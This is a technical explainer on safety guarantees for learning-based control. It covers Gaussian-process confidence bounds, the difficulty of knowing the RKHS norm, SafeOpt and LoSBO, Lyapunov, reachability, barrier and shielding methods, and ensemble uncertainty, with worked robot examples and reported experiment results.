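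The formula for σ does not contain the measured values. A second measurement at 10 centimetres reduces σ at 15 centimetres from 0.26 to 0.085 whether the new reading is 1 millimetre or 10 millimetres, even though a reading of 10 millimetres would suggest that the kernel is wrong for this floor.

### A bound for every input at once

If f really were a random draw from the distribution that the method starts with, its value at any single input would be within 2σ of μ with a probability of about 95%. That is too weak for a safety certificate, which needs the bound to hold in every state at once. The drift of a real robot is also a fixed, unknown function, not a draw from a distribution that the builders chose. They need a number β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

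|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z) for every z and after any number of measurements.

A model with such a bound is well calibrated in the sense Berkenkamp and colleagues require, and the functions that stay inside the band form a confidence set. The bound holds after any number of measurements, even if the agent uses earlier results to decide where to measure next, so it gives a confidence sequence.

Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, gave the first widely used bound of this form, for bounded noise, but its large constants made it very cautious. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, reduced the constants and allowed more kinds of noise. With λ of at least 1, their result allows

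β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

A tighter version follows from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's earlier doctoral thesis, although, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) note in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, machine learning researchers have seldom used it:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2(G + ln(1/δ))), where G = ½ ln det(I + K/λ).

**The norm bound B** is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of f, which measures how complex f is relative to the kernel. This term covers the error that would remain even if the measurements had no noise, because f can differ from its estimate between the measured inputs.

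**The noise level R** limits how often large measurement errors occur. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning large errors are at least as rare as for a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Noise that averages zero and never exceeds R in size qualifies.

**The information gain G** measures how much the measurements reveal about f. In the example, one measurement gives G = 2.31. A second measurement at 20 centimetres would raise G only to 2.65, because it would mostly repeat information from the first. A second measurement at 60 centimetres would instead raise G to 4.61, almost double. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula uses γ, the largest information gain possible with the same number of measurements, which is harder to compute than G.

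**The confidence error δ** has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm and a square root.

With B = 5, R = 0.1 and δ = 5%, β is 5 + √(2(2.31 + 3.00)), or 8.26. At 15 centimetres, the drift is 0.96 ± 2.18 millimetres, or at most about 3.1 millimetres. A second measurement at 10 centimetres raises β to 8.71 but shrinks σ so much that the margin falls to 0.74 millimetres. At 60 centimetres, the margin after one measurement is 8.2 millimetres, which is useless because B = 5 alone limits the drift to 5 millimetres.

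Reducing δ from 5% to 0.005% raises β from 8.26 to only 9.94. Doubling B raises it to 13.26.

The band does not necessarily narrow as data accumulate. At the measured inputs, the average of σ² is roughly proportional to γ/t, while β grows with √γ, so the typical width of the band is about γ/√t. This shrinks only if γ grows more slowly than √t. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) notes that performance guarantees of this kind are incomplete without a bound on γ, which is difficult to obtain. For some kernels, Chowdhury and Gopalan's analysis could not show that an optimiser's average loss per try goes to zero. Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu (2023) addressed this gap with tighter bounds in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*.

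A robot's next state has several components, such as position and speed, and each needs its own band. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) covers the case in which each component has its own norm bound, so the builders have to supply a value of B for each one.

### Why nobody knows B

The builders can measure the noise, compute G from the inputs and choose δ, but they have to know B before they start and cannot get it from the data.

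The simplest functions with a finite RKHS norm are weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(z) = Σ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ). The squared norm is Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs of bumps. A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. Other functions in the space are limits of such sums.

A norm bound limits the slope. For the squared exponential kernel, the slope is at most B/ℓ, which is 0.25 millimetres per centimetre in the example. But a limit on the slope does not bound the norm, because the norm grows much faster than the slope as detail gets finer. Suppose the drift rises and falls in a long series of equal ripples. Shortening their wavelength from 40 to 20 centimetres doubles the steepest slope but multiplies the norm by about 1,600. If the floor's grip changes abruptly at the edge of a mat, the norm is infinite.

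The norm also depends on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norms of some simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1 for three kernels of increasing smoothness. The norms of sin(2πx) are 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. The norm of |x|, which has a kink at zero, is 1.53 for the roughest kernel and infinite for the other two.

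Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number, except in trivial cases. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a later paper for control engineers, describes deriving a reliable bound from such knowledge as impossible at present. Better versions of β have not removed the problem. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) extends the bounds to new kinds of noise but still assumes that B is known.

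The kernel's settings add to the difficulty because a function can have a finite norm for a short length scale and an infinite norm for a longer one. Software usually fits the length scale to the data during learning, and theory for this practice is developing only slowly.

### What a wrong value does to safety

Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences in safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same bounds for a simpler problem. An engineer wants to find the controller setting x with the best performance f(x) but must never try a setting whose performance is below a safety limit h. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for this, starts from at least one setting that the engineer knows to be safe and repeats three steps:

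1. It computes the lower limit μ(x) − βσ(x) for each setting already shown to be safe.
2. It adds a new setting x′ to the safe ones if, for some safe x, this lower limit minus L times the distance from x to x′ is still at least h. Here L is a known limit on the slope of f.
3. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might help to prove others safe, it tries the most uncertain one.

The guarantee holds only if β is valid. As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every existing implementation used a shortcut instead, typically a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

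They first checked how often the band with β = 2 fails to contain the true function. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. The regression used the correct kernel and noise variance. On average, the band failed to contain the entire function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average, so the band must have failed rarely for most of the functions and nearly always for many of the others.

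They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with a norm of 10, from random safe starting points. With β = 2, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With the valid formula for β, the correct norm and δ = 0.01, it never tried one. When the norm bound was lowered to 2.5, it tried one in 1,338 runs, although δ = 0.01 would allow only about 100.

According to the appendix to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the researchers chose this function because it showed many violations. The choice is fair because the guarantee should hold for every function within the norm bound, but its violation counts are not typical. The table covers all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs for each. The last row shows LoSBO, an algorithm that does not use B for safety. Final performance is scaled from 0% at the safety limit to 100% at the best possible setting.

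| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

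With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs was 0.859%, below the 1% that δ allows, but for the worst function more than one run in eight was unsafe. Engineers who tested the algorithm on many functions and looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the guarantee held.

Choosing a very large B to be safe does not work either, because a larger B can keep the algorithm from ever starting to explore. This happened in 30% of runs with B set to the correct norm and in 68% with B set to twice that value.

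A larger B can stop the robot from exploring. Suppose it moves towards the ledge in steps of 5 centimetres and may enter a new position only if the upper limit on the drift there is below 4 millimetres. After the measurement at 20 centimetres, B = 5 gives an upper limit of 3.1 millimetres at 15 centimetres, so the robot can go there and measure again. B = 10 gives 4.5 millimetres, so it must stay where it is. If the readings stay near 1 millimetre, repeating the measurement at 20 centimetres never brings this limit below 4 millimetres, because the repetitions cannot reduce σ at 15 centimetres below about 0.25 and β grows slightly with each one.

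Smaller grid steps would let this robot move again, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt impractical beyond about three dimensions.

### Safety from slope and noise limits alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, is Fiedler and colleagues' own answer to the problem. It keeps the Gaussian process for deciding which settings look promising, but it does not use the process to decide which are safe. If a try at x gives the measurement y, LoSBO adds x′ to the safe settings only if

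y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Here d is the distance between the two settings, L is the limit on the slope, and E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof is short:

1. The measurement is f(x) plus an error no larger than E, so f(x) is at least y − E.
2. The function cannot fall faster than L per unit of distance, so f(x′) is at least f(x) − L · d(x, x′).
3. Together, these give f(x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′), which is at least h for every setting that LoSBO adds.

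The initial settings are safe by assumption, so the algorithm never tries an unsafe one. The result has no δ because it holds with certainty if the assumptions are true. A wrong kernel, length scale or β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. In the experiments, LoSBO used β = 2, the shortcut that had made SafeOpt unsafe, and had the best final performance in the table.

The same reasoning gives a confidence set for a transition model. If the robot's drift changes by at most 0.25 millimetres per centimetre and no measurement is off by more than 0.3 millimetres, a reading of 1 millimetre at 20 centimetres limits the drift at 15 centimetres to 1 + 0.3 + 1.25 = 2.55 millimetres. This is tighter than the 3.1 millimetres from the Gaussian process with a norm bound of B = 5, which implies the same slope limit. But additional data help less than they do with the Gaussian process. After a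 second reading of 1 millimetre at 10 centimetres, the margin at 15 centimetres is still 1.55 millimetres, compared with 0.74 for the Gaussian process. The slope limit allows sharp zigzags between measurements that the norm bound excludes, and repeated measurements do not average out the noise under this method.

LoSBO still needs valid values for L and E. If the true slope is steeper than L, the proof fails, as it does when B is understated. The advantage is that engineers can judge a slope, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Critics reply that L and E are also usually unknown, and that L is hard to estimate. Fiedler and colleagues point out that measuring the slope on the real system doesn't solve this, because the measurements would themselves have to be safe.

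The LoSBO experiments used a Lipschitz bound L computed from the true function, plus 10%. The absence of violations therefore confirms the proof and the code, but it is not evidence that engineers can find a valid L in practice. LoSBO also needs a limit on the noise, which may not exist, since normally distributed noise has none. No proof shows that LoSBO will find good settings, and its developers suspect that it explores poorly on some functions, although they did not encounter one.

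### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach still uses the norm but tries to estimate it from data. Data alone can only give a lower limit. Without noise, the smoothest function that passes through all the measurements has a norm no larger than that of f. But a function with a narrow spike between two measurements can fit them equally well and have an arbitrarily large norm. An upper limit therefore requires a further assumption about how f behaves away from the measurements.

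Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, base this assumption on random functions:

1. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, apart from noise, and differ elsewhere.
2. It computes the norm of each and sorts the norms by size.
3. It may discard some of the largest, almost 80 of them with the settings in the paper, and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network also estimates the norm, but its estimate can only make B larger.

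Additional measurements constrain the random functions more, so the estimate gets tighter. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the algorithm underestimated the norm for only two of the functions.

The guarantee assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on f and makes their method essentially Bayesian. If the floor has an oily patch unlike anything in the random functions, B can be too small. The test on 200 functions was unlikely to reveal this, because the test functions were also random sums of kernel bumps. An earlier version of the method, *PACSBO* by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), assumed instead that the average norm of the random functions is at least the true norm, which is just as hard to check.

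The guaranteed probability of safety is also lower than 1 − δ. With the paper's settings, we can be 99% confident that B is large enough with probability 90%. For δ = 0.01, the guaranteed probability is therefore 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

In the experiments, the algorithm did better than SafeOpt with a fixed guess, B, for the function's norm. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings with B = 1, and with B = 25 it was too cautious to find the best setting in the available tries. The new algorithm found the best setting and stayed safe. It also stayed safe while adjusting policies for six simulated machines, including a lunar lander and a running robot, after the researchers had changed the simulated conditions. On a real pendulum, it improved a balancing controller over 30 iterations without an unsafe try.

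Part of the improvement comes from estimating a separate norm for small regions around the measurements. The function is often roughest where the system is unsafe. For example, a system might multiply its distance from the target by a at every step. It slowly approaches the target if a = 0.9999 but moves away exponentially if a = 1.0001. This tiny change in a changes the long-run performance enormously, which makes the norm for the whole range of settings very large. A norm for the safe region alone can be much smaller and lets the algorithm explore further.

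Wenzel and colleagues avoid a prior by sampling the function very densely, on finer and finer grids. They compute the norm of the smoothest function through each set of points and extrapolate to the value at which these norms level off. Their theory gives the rate at which the norms should level off if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. In the 16 test cases with a known finite norm, the estimates were within about 0.1% of it. A second version is meant to give an upper limit and did so in every case but one, where it returned 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880.

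That error is negligible, but it shows that the result is an estimate, not a proven limit. The theory is exact only as the grid becomes infinitely fine. The method also needs noise-free measurements at any input, up to 513 for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. This suits functions that engineers can evaluate on a computer. In the paper's application, the function is a slow controller that they want to replace with a fast approximation. But the robot's builders would have to drive it all over the platform, including the edge, before they knew where it was safe.

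If some failures are acceptable, the builders need not assume anything about the smoothness of the safety function. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) limits the fraction of unsafe tries instead of ruling them out. Its algorithm adjusts how cautious it is using feedback on the safety of earlier tries. If the feedback is exact, the fraction stays within the chosen limit for any safety function. If the feedback is noisy, the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the builders know how likely large measurement errors are. A limit of 5% over 100 tries allows a robot to fall five times, which may be acceptable for a cheap robot above a soft mat but not for one working above people.

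## Turning one-step bounds into safety over time

The simulation lemma extends a one-step error bound to a whole run, but the resulting bound grows with the horizon, so it doesn't help with a system that runs indefinitely. Control engineers instead look for a property that every step preserves. They may show that the system always moves closer to a goal, compute every state it might reach, or allow an action only if a safe way back will still exist after it. Each method needs an error bound that holds in all states simultaneously, such as the band μ ± βσ from a Gaussian process.

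### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function v gives each state a number, zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else. Suppose a policy lowers v at every step from every state in the region where v is at most c. A system that starts in this region can never leave it, because v would have to rise above c. The system also gradually approaches the goal. Engineers call this region a region of attraction.

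Berkenkamp and colleagues apply this idea to a learned model of a system without randomness. They know the next state only to within the error band, and they cannot check infinitely many states, so they check a grid and add a margin for each problem. At every grid point x in the region, the policy must satisfy

v(μ(x)) + L_v βσ(x) < v(x) − L_Δ τ.

Here μ(x) is the predicted next state under the policy, and τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. The constant L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v limits how much the change in v can differ between nearby states. If every grid point passes, v decreases from every state in the region with probability at least 1 − δ.

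Suppose the robot follows a line, and v is its distance x from the line in centimetres. Its policy corrects 20% of this distance on each move, so the model predicts a next distance of 0.8x. With L_v = 1, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.2, L_Δ is 2.2. If the model's error is at most 0.5 centimetres and τ is 0.1 centimetres, the condition is 0.8x + 0.5 < x − 0.22, which holds only if x is greater than 3.6 centimetres.

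| Model error βσ | Grid distance τ | The check passes beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm | 0.1 cm | 1.6 cm |
| 0.5 cm | 0.1 cm | 3.6 cm |
| 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 8.0 cm |
| 2 cm | 0.1 cm | 11.1 cm |

If there is a ledge 10 centimetres from the line, the model in the last row is too inaccurate to certify anything. More data can reduce the first margin, and more computation can reduce the second. If the builders replace the policy with a neural network that steers identically, but they can prove only that L_π is at most 10, the second row's 3.6 centimetres becomes 8.5.

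Close to the goal, the condition always fails because v can barely decrease. Berkenkamp and colleagues handle this area by assuming an initial safe policy. In the example, the robot would be safe even without this assumption. If it starts within 3.6 centimetres of the line, its next distance is at most 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.5 = 3.38 centimetres, so it stays within 3.6 centimetres, although it may never settle on the line. Far from the data, σ grows until the condition fails again, which sets the outer edge of the certified region.

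The grid is the main obstacle for larger systems. With 1,000 points per axis, it has a million points in two dimensions and 10¹⁸ in six. At a million checks per second, the two-dimensional grid takes one second and the six-dimensional grid about 32,000 years. Keeping the same τ in six dimensions as in two would take even longer, because the theorem measures τ by adding up the distances along all the axes. The grid would need three times as many points per axis, or 729 times as many in total. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where necessary. They also point out that the check does not have to run in real time, since the robot can keep using an earlier certified policy.

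The idealised algorithm chooses the policy with the largest certifiable region, but finding that policy is intractable. The practical version trains a neural network policy by gradient descent, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition, and then computes the certifiable region for the trained policy. If the region has shrunk, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy. The safety theorem still applies because it covers any policy that passes the check. However, the practical version loses the guarantee that exploration will eventually certify nearly everything that can be certified with the given Lyapunov function.

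They tested it on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The motor is too weak to keep the pendulum from falling once it tilts beyond a certain angle. The algorithm started with a simplified physical model with too low a mass and no friction, and it used the policy's predicted future cost as v. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true safe region, control had improved greatly, and the pendulum had never fallen.

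The theorem does not cover this run because the researchers set β to 2 instead of using the valid formula. They acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, not for all states together. The same shortcut made SafeOpt unsafe in tests by Fiedler and colleagues.

### Following every possible state

A Lyapunov check certifies a whole region in advance, but a robot that plans as it goes needs to check only its next few moves. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one action, then uses that set as the possible starting states for the next action, and so on. If every set avoids the ledge, the plan is safe. The error band holds in all states at once, so the sets contain the true path at every step with probability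 at least 1 − δ, however long the plan is.

The difficulty is that the sets swell. Koller and colleagues use ellipsoids, and each step enlarges them in several ways:

- The dynamics stretch the uncertainty that is already there.
- The model's error at the centre of the set adds to it.
- The unknown part of the dynamics may differ between the centre and the edge, so a larger set also needs a larger allowance for error.
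- The combined result is usually not an ellipsoid, so the program has to enclose it in a bigger one.

On the domed platform, each step multiplies deviations by 1.1. Suppose the model's error at the centre is at most 1 millimetre, and the unknown part of the dynamics changes by at most 0.1 millimetres per millimetre of position. In one step, a set of possible positions with radius r millimetres then grows to radius 1.1r + 0.1r + 1. Starting from a known position, the radius is 26 millimetres after 10 steps, 19 centimetres after 20 and 1.2 metres after 30.

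Much of this growth comes from ignoring that the robot will observe its position and correct its course. Koller and colleagues therefore plan a feedback rule for each step, made up of a planned action plus a correction proportional to the distance from the centre of the set. If the correction reduces the factor 1.1 to 0.7, the new radius is 0.7r + 0.1r + 1, and it never exceeds 5 millimetres. The program also checks that the largest correction any state in the set could require is within the motors' limits.

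The allowance for differences within a set requires a Lipschitz constant for the unknown part of the dynamics. A longer version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), gives an alternative that linearises the learned model and needs such constants only for the physical model, the estimate μ and the uncertainty σ, all of which the builders know. This alternative still requires a valid β. Conformal reachability instead sets the size of the sets from the model's errors on held-out runs.

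A plan that is safe for five steps could still leave the robot moving too fast to stop at the sixth. Koller and colleagues prevent this with a backup controller that can keep the system inside a known safe region forever:

1. The system starts in the safe region.
2. At each step, the program looks for a plan whose final set lies entirely inside the safe region.
3. If it finds one, the system carries out the first action, and the program plans again.
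4. If it finds none, the system follows the rest of the last valid plan and then switches to the backup controller.

The system therefore always has a proven way to return to the region where the backup controller works, and the theorem guarantees safety for all time with probability at least 1 − δ. But the builders have to supply both the backup controller and its region, and Koller and colleagues describe these as difficult to find for general systems.

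One experiment tested planning horizons of one to five steps on a simulated pendulum, starting from 25 measurements inside the safe region. With a horizon of one, the pendulum could go only one step outside the region, and the algorithm soon stopped learning anything new. With a horizon of five, the set of states predicted for the last step was at first too large to fit back inside the region. A horizon of four gave the most information, but the experiment did not report how many times the pendulum fell. It again used β = 2, so the guarantee applies to an idealised version of the algorithm rather than the one tested. The safe region was also a cautious approximation of the backup controller's true region of attraction, which the builders of a real machine would not know.

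### Working backwards and monitoring confidence

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* works backwards from the forbidden states. It treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance that represents the unknown part of the dynamics. For each state x, the method computes V(x), the clearance from the forbidden states that the controller can guarantee at all future times. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. Inside this set, the learning algorithm can take any action. At the edge, the method imposes the action that best preserves V.

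This method allows as much freedom as the disturbance bounds permit, but it usually computes V on a grid, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Recomputing V can take seconds or minutes, and the bounds may turn out to be wrong in the meantime. The bounds come from a Gaussian process and contain the true disturbance with a chosen probability at each state, but that probability doesn't apply to all states jointly.

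The bounds don't have to be right everywhere. For the system to leave the safe set, its value must fall continuously from its current level to below zero, passing through every level in between. If the bounds are right at every state on one of these levels, the safe controller can stop the value from falling below that level. The program can therefore use new measurements to update the probability that such a level exists, and impose the safe action when this probability falls below a threshold.

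This filter gives a lower limit on the probability of staying safe for all time, but the calculation involves infinitely many states. Numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at once, so the program has to approximate the probability from a few sample points.

A faster filter checks only the current state. Suppose the original bounds on a gust's effect were ±0.2 metres per second squared, with 95% confidence. After new measurements, the estimate at the current state is 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The probability that the true effect is within the bounds is now about 84%. If the threshold is 90%, the safe controller takes over, even though the system is still well inside the computed safe set.

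The researchers used this faster filter on a real quadrotor drone as it learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The quadrotor began in mid-air with an untrained controller and never crashed. When the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not account for, the quadrotor retreated from the disturbed air. Without the filter, the same disturbance could make it hit the ground. These tests on real hardware are encouraging, but the faster filter has weaker theoretical support. It guarantees only that V will not fall at that moment, with at least the computed probability. The researchers call the filter a useful heuristic for avoiding unexplored regions.

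### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function has to fall at every step, which is more than safety requires. A barrier function h, which is negative in every unsafe state, only has to stay at zero or above. From every state where h is at least zero, the policy must keep it at least zero in every next state inside the learned model's error band. A system that starts with h at zero or above then never becomes unsafe.

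The earlier barrier for the robot rolling towards the ledge was its distance d from the ledge minus the braking distance v²/2, where v is now its speed. This assumes the brakes slow it by exactly 1 metre per second squared. If the learned model can predict acceleration only to within 0.2, full braking may slow the robot by as little as 0.8, so the builders have to use the barrier h = d − v²/1.6. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot may need 15.6 centimetres to stop instead of 12.5.

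With this barrier, the robot can check an action by looking only one step ahead. Suppose it is 29 centimetres from the ledge, moving at 0.5 metres per second, and chooses an action every tenth of a second.

| Action | Prediction | Distance left | Braking distance | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up by 1 m/s² | Expected | 23.5 cm | 22.5 cm | +1.0 cm |
| Speed up by 1 m/s² | Worst case | 23.4 cm | 24.0 cm | −0.6 cm |
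| Keep the same speed | Worst case | 23.9 cm | 16.9 cm | +7.0 cm |

Speeding up is safe if the model's estimate is exact, but not under every model in the confidence set, so the robot is not allowed to speed up. It can keep the same speed, because full braking will still be enough at the next step under every model in the set.

This check is quick because the barrier already accounts for future steps. The hard part is finding the barrier. The builders could write this one down because the robot moves in a straight line and has simple brakes.

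### Learning the barrier

Luo and Ma, in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), let a neural network learn the barrier. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts with a safe policy that earns little reward and repeatedly improves its model, barrier and policy. The barrier has the form

h(s) = 1 − ln(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s).

Here f is the neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and B is a function the researchers write by hand to be near zero in typical safe states and above 1 in every unsafe state. Whatever the network computes, h is about 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 in the starting state and negative in every unsafe state. The network therefore only has to learn the remaining requirement, that the policy never leads from a state where h is at least zero to one where h is negative.

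The program trains the barrier network by searching for states that violate this requirement and adjusting the network to remove the violations. This method needs no grid, so it may suit systems with too many dimensions for a Lyapunov check. To collect data, the agent considers several random variations of its policy's action and takes one that keeps it inside the barrier even in the worst case. If none does, it follows the certified policy.

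Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks with two to four state variables. In two, the agent had to balance a pendulum, either upright or tilted as far as the motor could hold it. In the other two, it had to move a cart far to one side or swing the pole on the cart widely, without letting the pole drop. In every task except the upright pendulum, the highest rewards were close to the safety limit.

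In four runs of each task, CRABS had no violations. The four comparison algorithms typically had hundreds, and even on the simplest pendulum task they needed at least 80 unsafe runs. Two of them had also learned from 40,000 steps of earlier data, including unsafe runs that did not count towards their totals. CRABS's safety came with lower rewards on the two cart tasks, where soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, did best. A version of CRABS with a hand-designed barrier had low rewards and many violations.

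The proof behind CRABS does not cover these runs. It requires error bounds that contain the true dynamics, but the program trains several neural networks and treats their average predictions as the only possible next states. If all the networks make the same mistake, the barrier does not protect against it. Luo and Ma call this approach a heuristic and describe obtaining a model with valid bounds as an open problem. The search for violations is also incomplete, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

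### Shields that check the way back

A recovery-based shield requires only a small region where a simple backup controller is safe, whereas a barrier describes the whole safe region in advance. During operation, the shield checks whether the system can return to that small region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) combines such a shield with a model that the agent learns as it acts.

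Before each action, the program predicts one step with the learned policy and then up to 100 steps with the backup controller. It represents the uncertainty at each step as an ellipsoid. If every ellipsoid stays in the safe area and the last one lies inside the backup controller's region, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

These ellipsoids are meant to contain nearly all the probability, whereas Koller and colleagues' sets cover the worst case under the error band. This keeps the ellipsoids smaller but leaves some risk at every step. If each step has a failure probability of at most 0.01%, a 200-step run is safe with probability at least 98% and a 1,000-step run with probability at least 90%. Checking such a small risk by simulation would take about 46,000 recoveries for each action, so the program calculates the ellipsoids with formulas that treat the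 predicted states as normally distributed.

Goodall compared the shield with other methods on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test. The table compares it with whichever of two standard algorithms for constrained MDPs earned more reward. Those algorithms need no backup controller, so they start with less knowledge than the shielded agent.

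| Task | Reward with shield | Reward without shield | Safe runs without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a moving cart | 30.7 | 171.0 | 81% |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 | 73.2 | 88% |
| One central obstacle | 22.9 | 34.2 | 0% |
| Obstacle and boundary | 4.7 | 33.4 | 15% |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 | 33.4 | 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,005 | 98% |

Staying safe meant earning much less reward on the cart and obstacle tasks, though the higher rewards often came from policies that were almost never safe. Among the methods that were always safe, the shield had the highest average reward on seven of the ten tasks, including ties, even though two of the others knew the exact dynamics. Some of its leads were much smaller than the variation between runs.

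The perfect safety scores apply only to the end of training. Early on, before the model was well calibrated, the agent violated the safety limits, which on a real robot could mean a fall. The paper gives no total for these violations.

The formal guarantee also depends on approximations that the experiments do not fully support. On the obstacle tasks, predictions failed Goodall's tests for a normal distribution at most steps, including every step from the 12th to the 20th. With 5,000 samples, the tests could detect small deviations, so the ellipsoids may still be roughly right. But a failure probability of 0.01% depends on the far tails of the distribution, where a normal approximation is least reliable.

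The ellipsoids are also too small for the stated probability. The program uses a cutoff of 3.82 standard deviations, which leaves out less than 0.01% of a one-dimensional normal distribution on one side. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid with the same cutoff leaves out about 0.56%. The cutoff is still right for a single flat boundary, such as a speed limit, but the claim in the proof is that the whole ellipsoid contains the stated probability. The published guarantee therefore covers an idealised shield with correctly sized sets.

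The hopping robot shows how much the method depends on its backup controller. The backup controller's region was so small that the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot earns one point per step just for staying upright, so it could earn its reward of 1,000, which looks almost perfect, without using that policy.

Even this small region came from simulation, with 256 test runs for each candidate size. If all 256 succeed, we can be 95% confident only that the controller fails in less than about 1.2% of such runs, whereas the theorem assumes that it never fails. Goodall describes finding larger verified regions for complex robots as an open challenge and suggests that learned backup controllers may be necessary.

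## Guarantees for neural-network models and for direct trajectory tests

The formulas for a Gaussian process use a matrix with one row and one column for every measurement. Inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computation. The training time of a neural network grows roughly in proportion to the data, and its prediction time after training doesn't depend on how much data was used. Networks also work better with camera images and large numbers of state variables. But an ordinary network doesn't provide an equivalent of the band μ ± βσ, so the error bound has to come from another method.

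### What disagreement between networks measures

The most common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained to make the same prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which takes the average of the networks' outputs as the prediction and their mean squared distance from that average as the uncertainty. Networks trained from different random starting weights tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce.

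Suppose five networks, all trained on runs on a dry floor, predict that the robot will stop 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 millimetres from the ledge. The standard deviation of these predictions is 1.4 millimetres. If the floor is now wet, the robot may stop at 85 millimetres, and the mean prediction is then wrong by 15 millimetres, more than ten times the standard deviation. The predictions are close together because the networks learned from the same data, which included no runs on a wet floor.

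A proof based on an ensemble must therefore assume that the ensemble is good enough. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, allow an action only if some plan keeps all five networks' predictions within the safety limits. Their safety argument assumes that the true path always lies inside or between these predictions, which they call a very strong assumption. On four simulated tasks, the method had far fewer safety violations than standard algorithms, but not zero. Adding a physical model whose parameters were off by 20% reduced violations about tenfold.

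Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how well disagreement among the networks in a model matches real error, using a published five-network model of a four-legged robot and ten recorded 20-second episodes. Disagreement ranked errors well over predictions of up to 100 steps, or two seconds. Its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

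The disagreement was far too small, though. If errors followed a normal distribution with the stated standard deviation, 68% of them would be smaller than one standard deviation. Only 16% were that small at one step, and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, the stated standard deviation would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times larger over 100 steps and 42 times larger over 368, so no single correction factor works for all three lengths.

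Coverage was low partly because the five networks shared most of their parameters and the program fed their average prediction back into all of them at every step, which kept their predictions close together. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Other ensembles, made of fully separate networks, reached 48% on episodes not used in training. These results come from one robot with one gait, and the model's developers had used the disagreement between networks only as a penalty on reward, not as an error bound.

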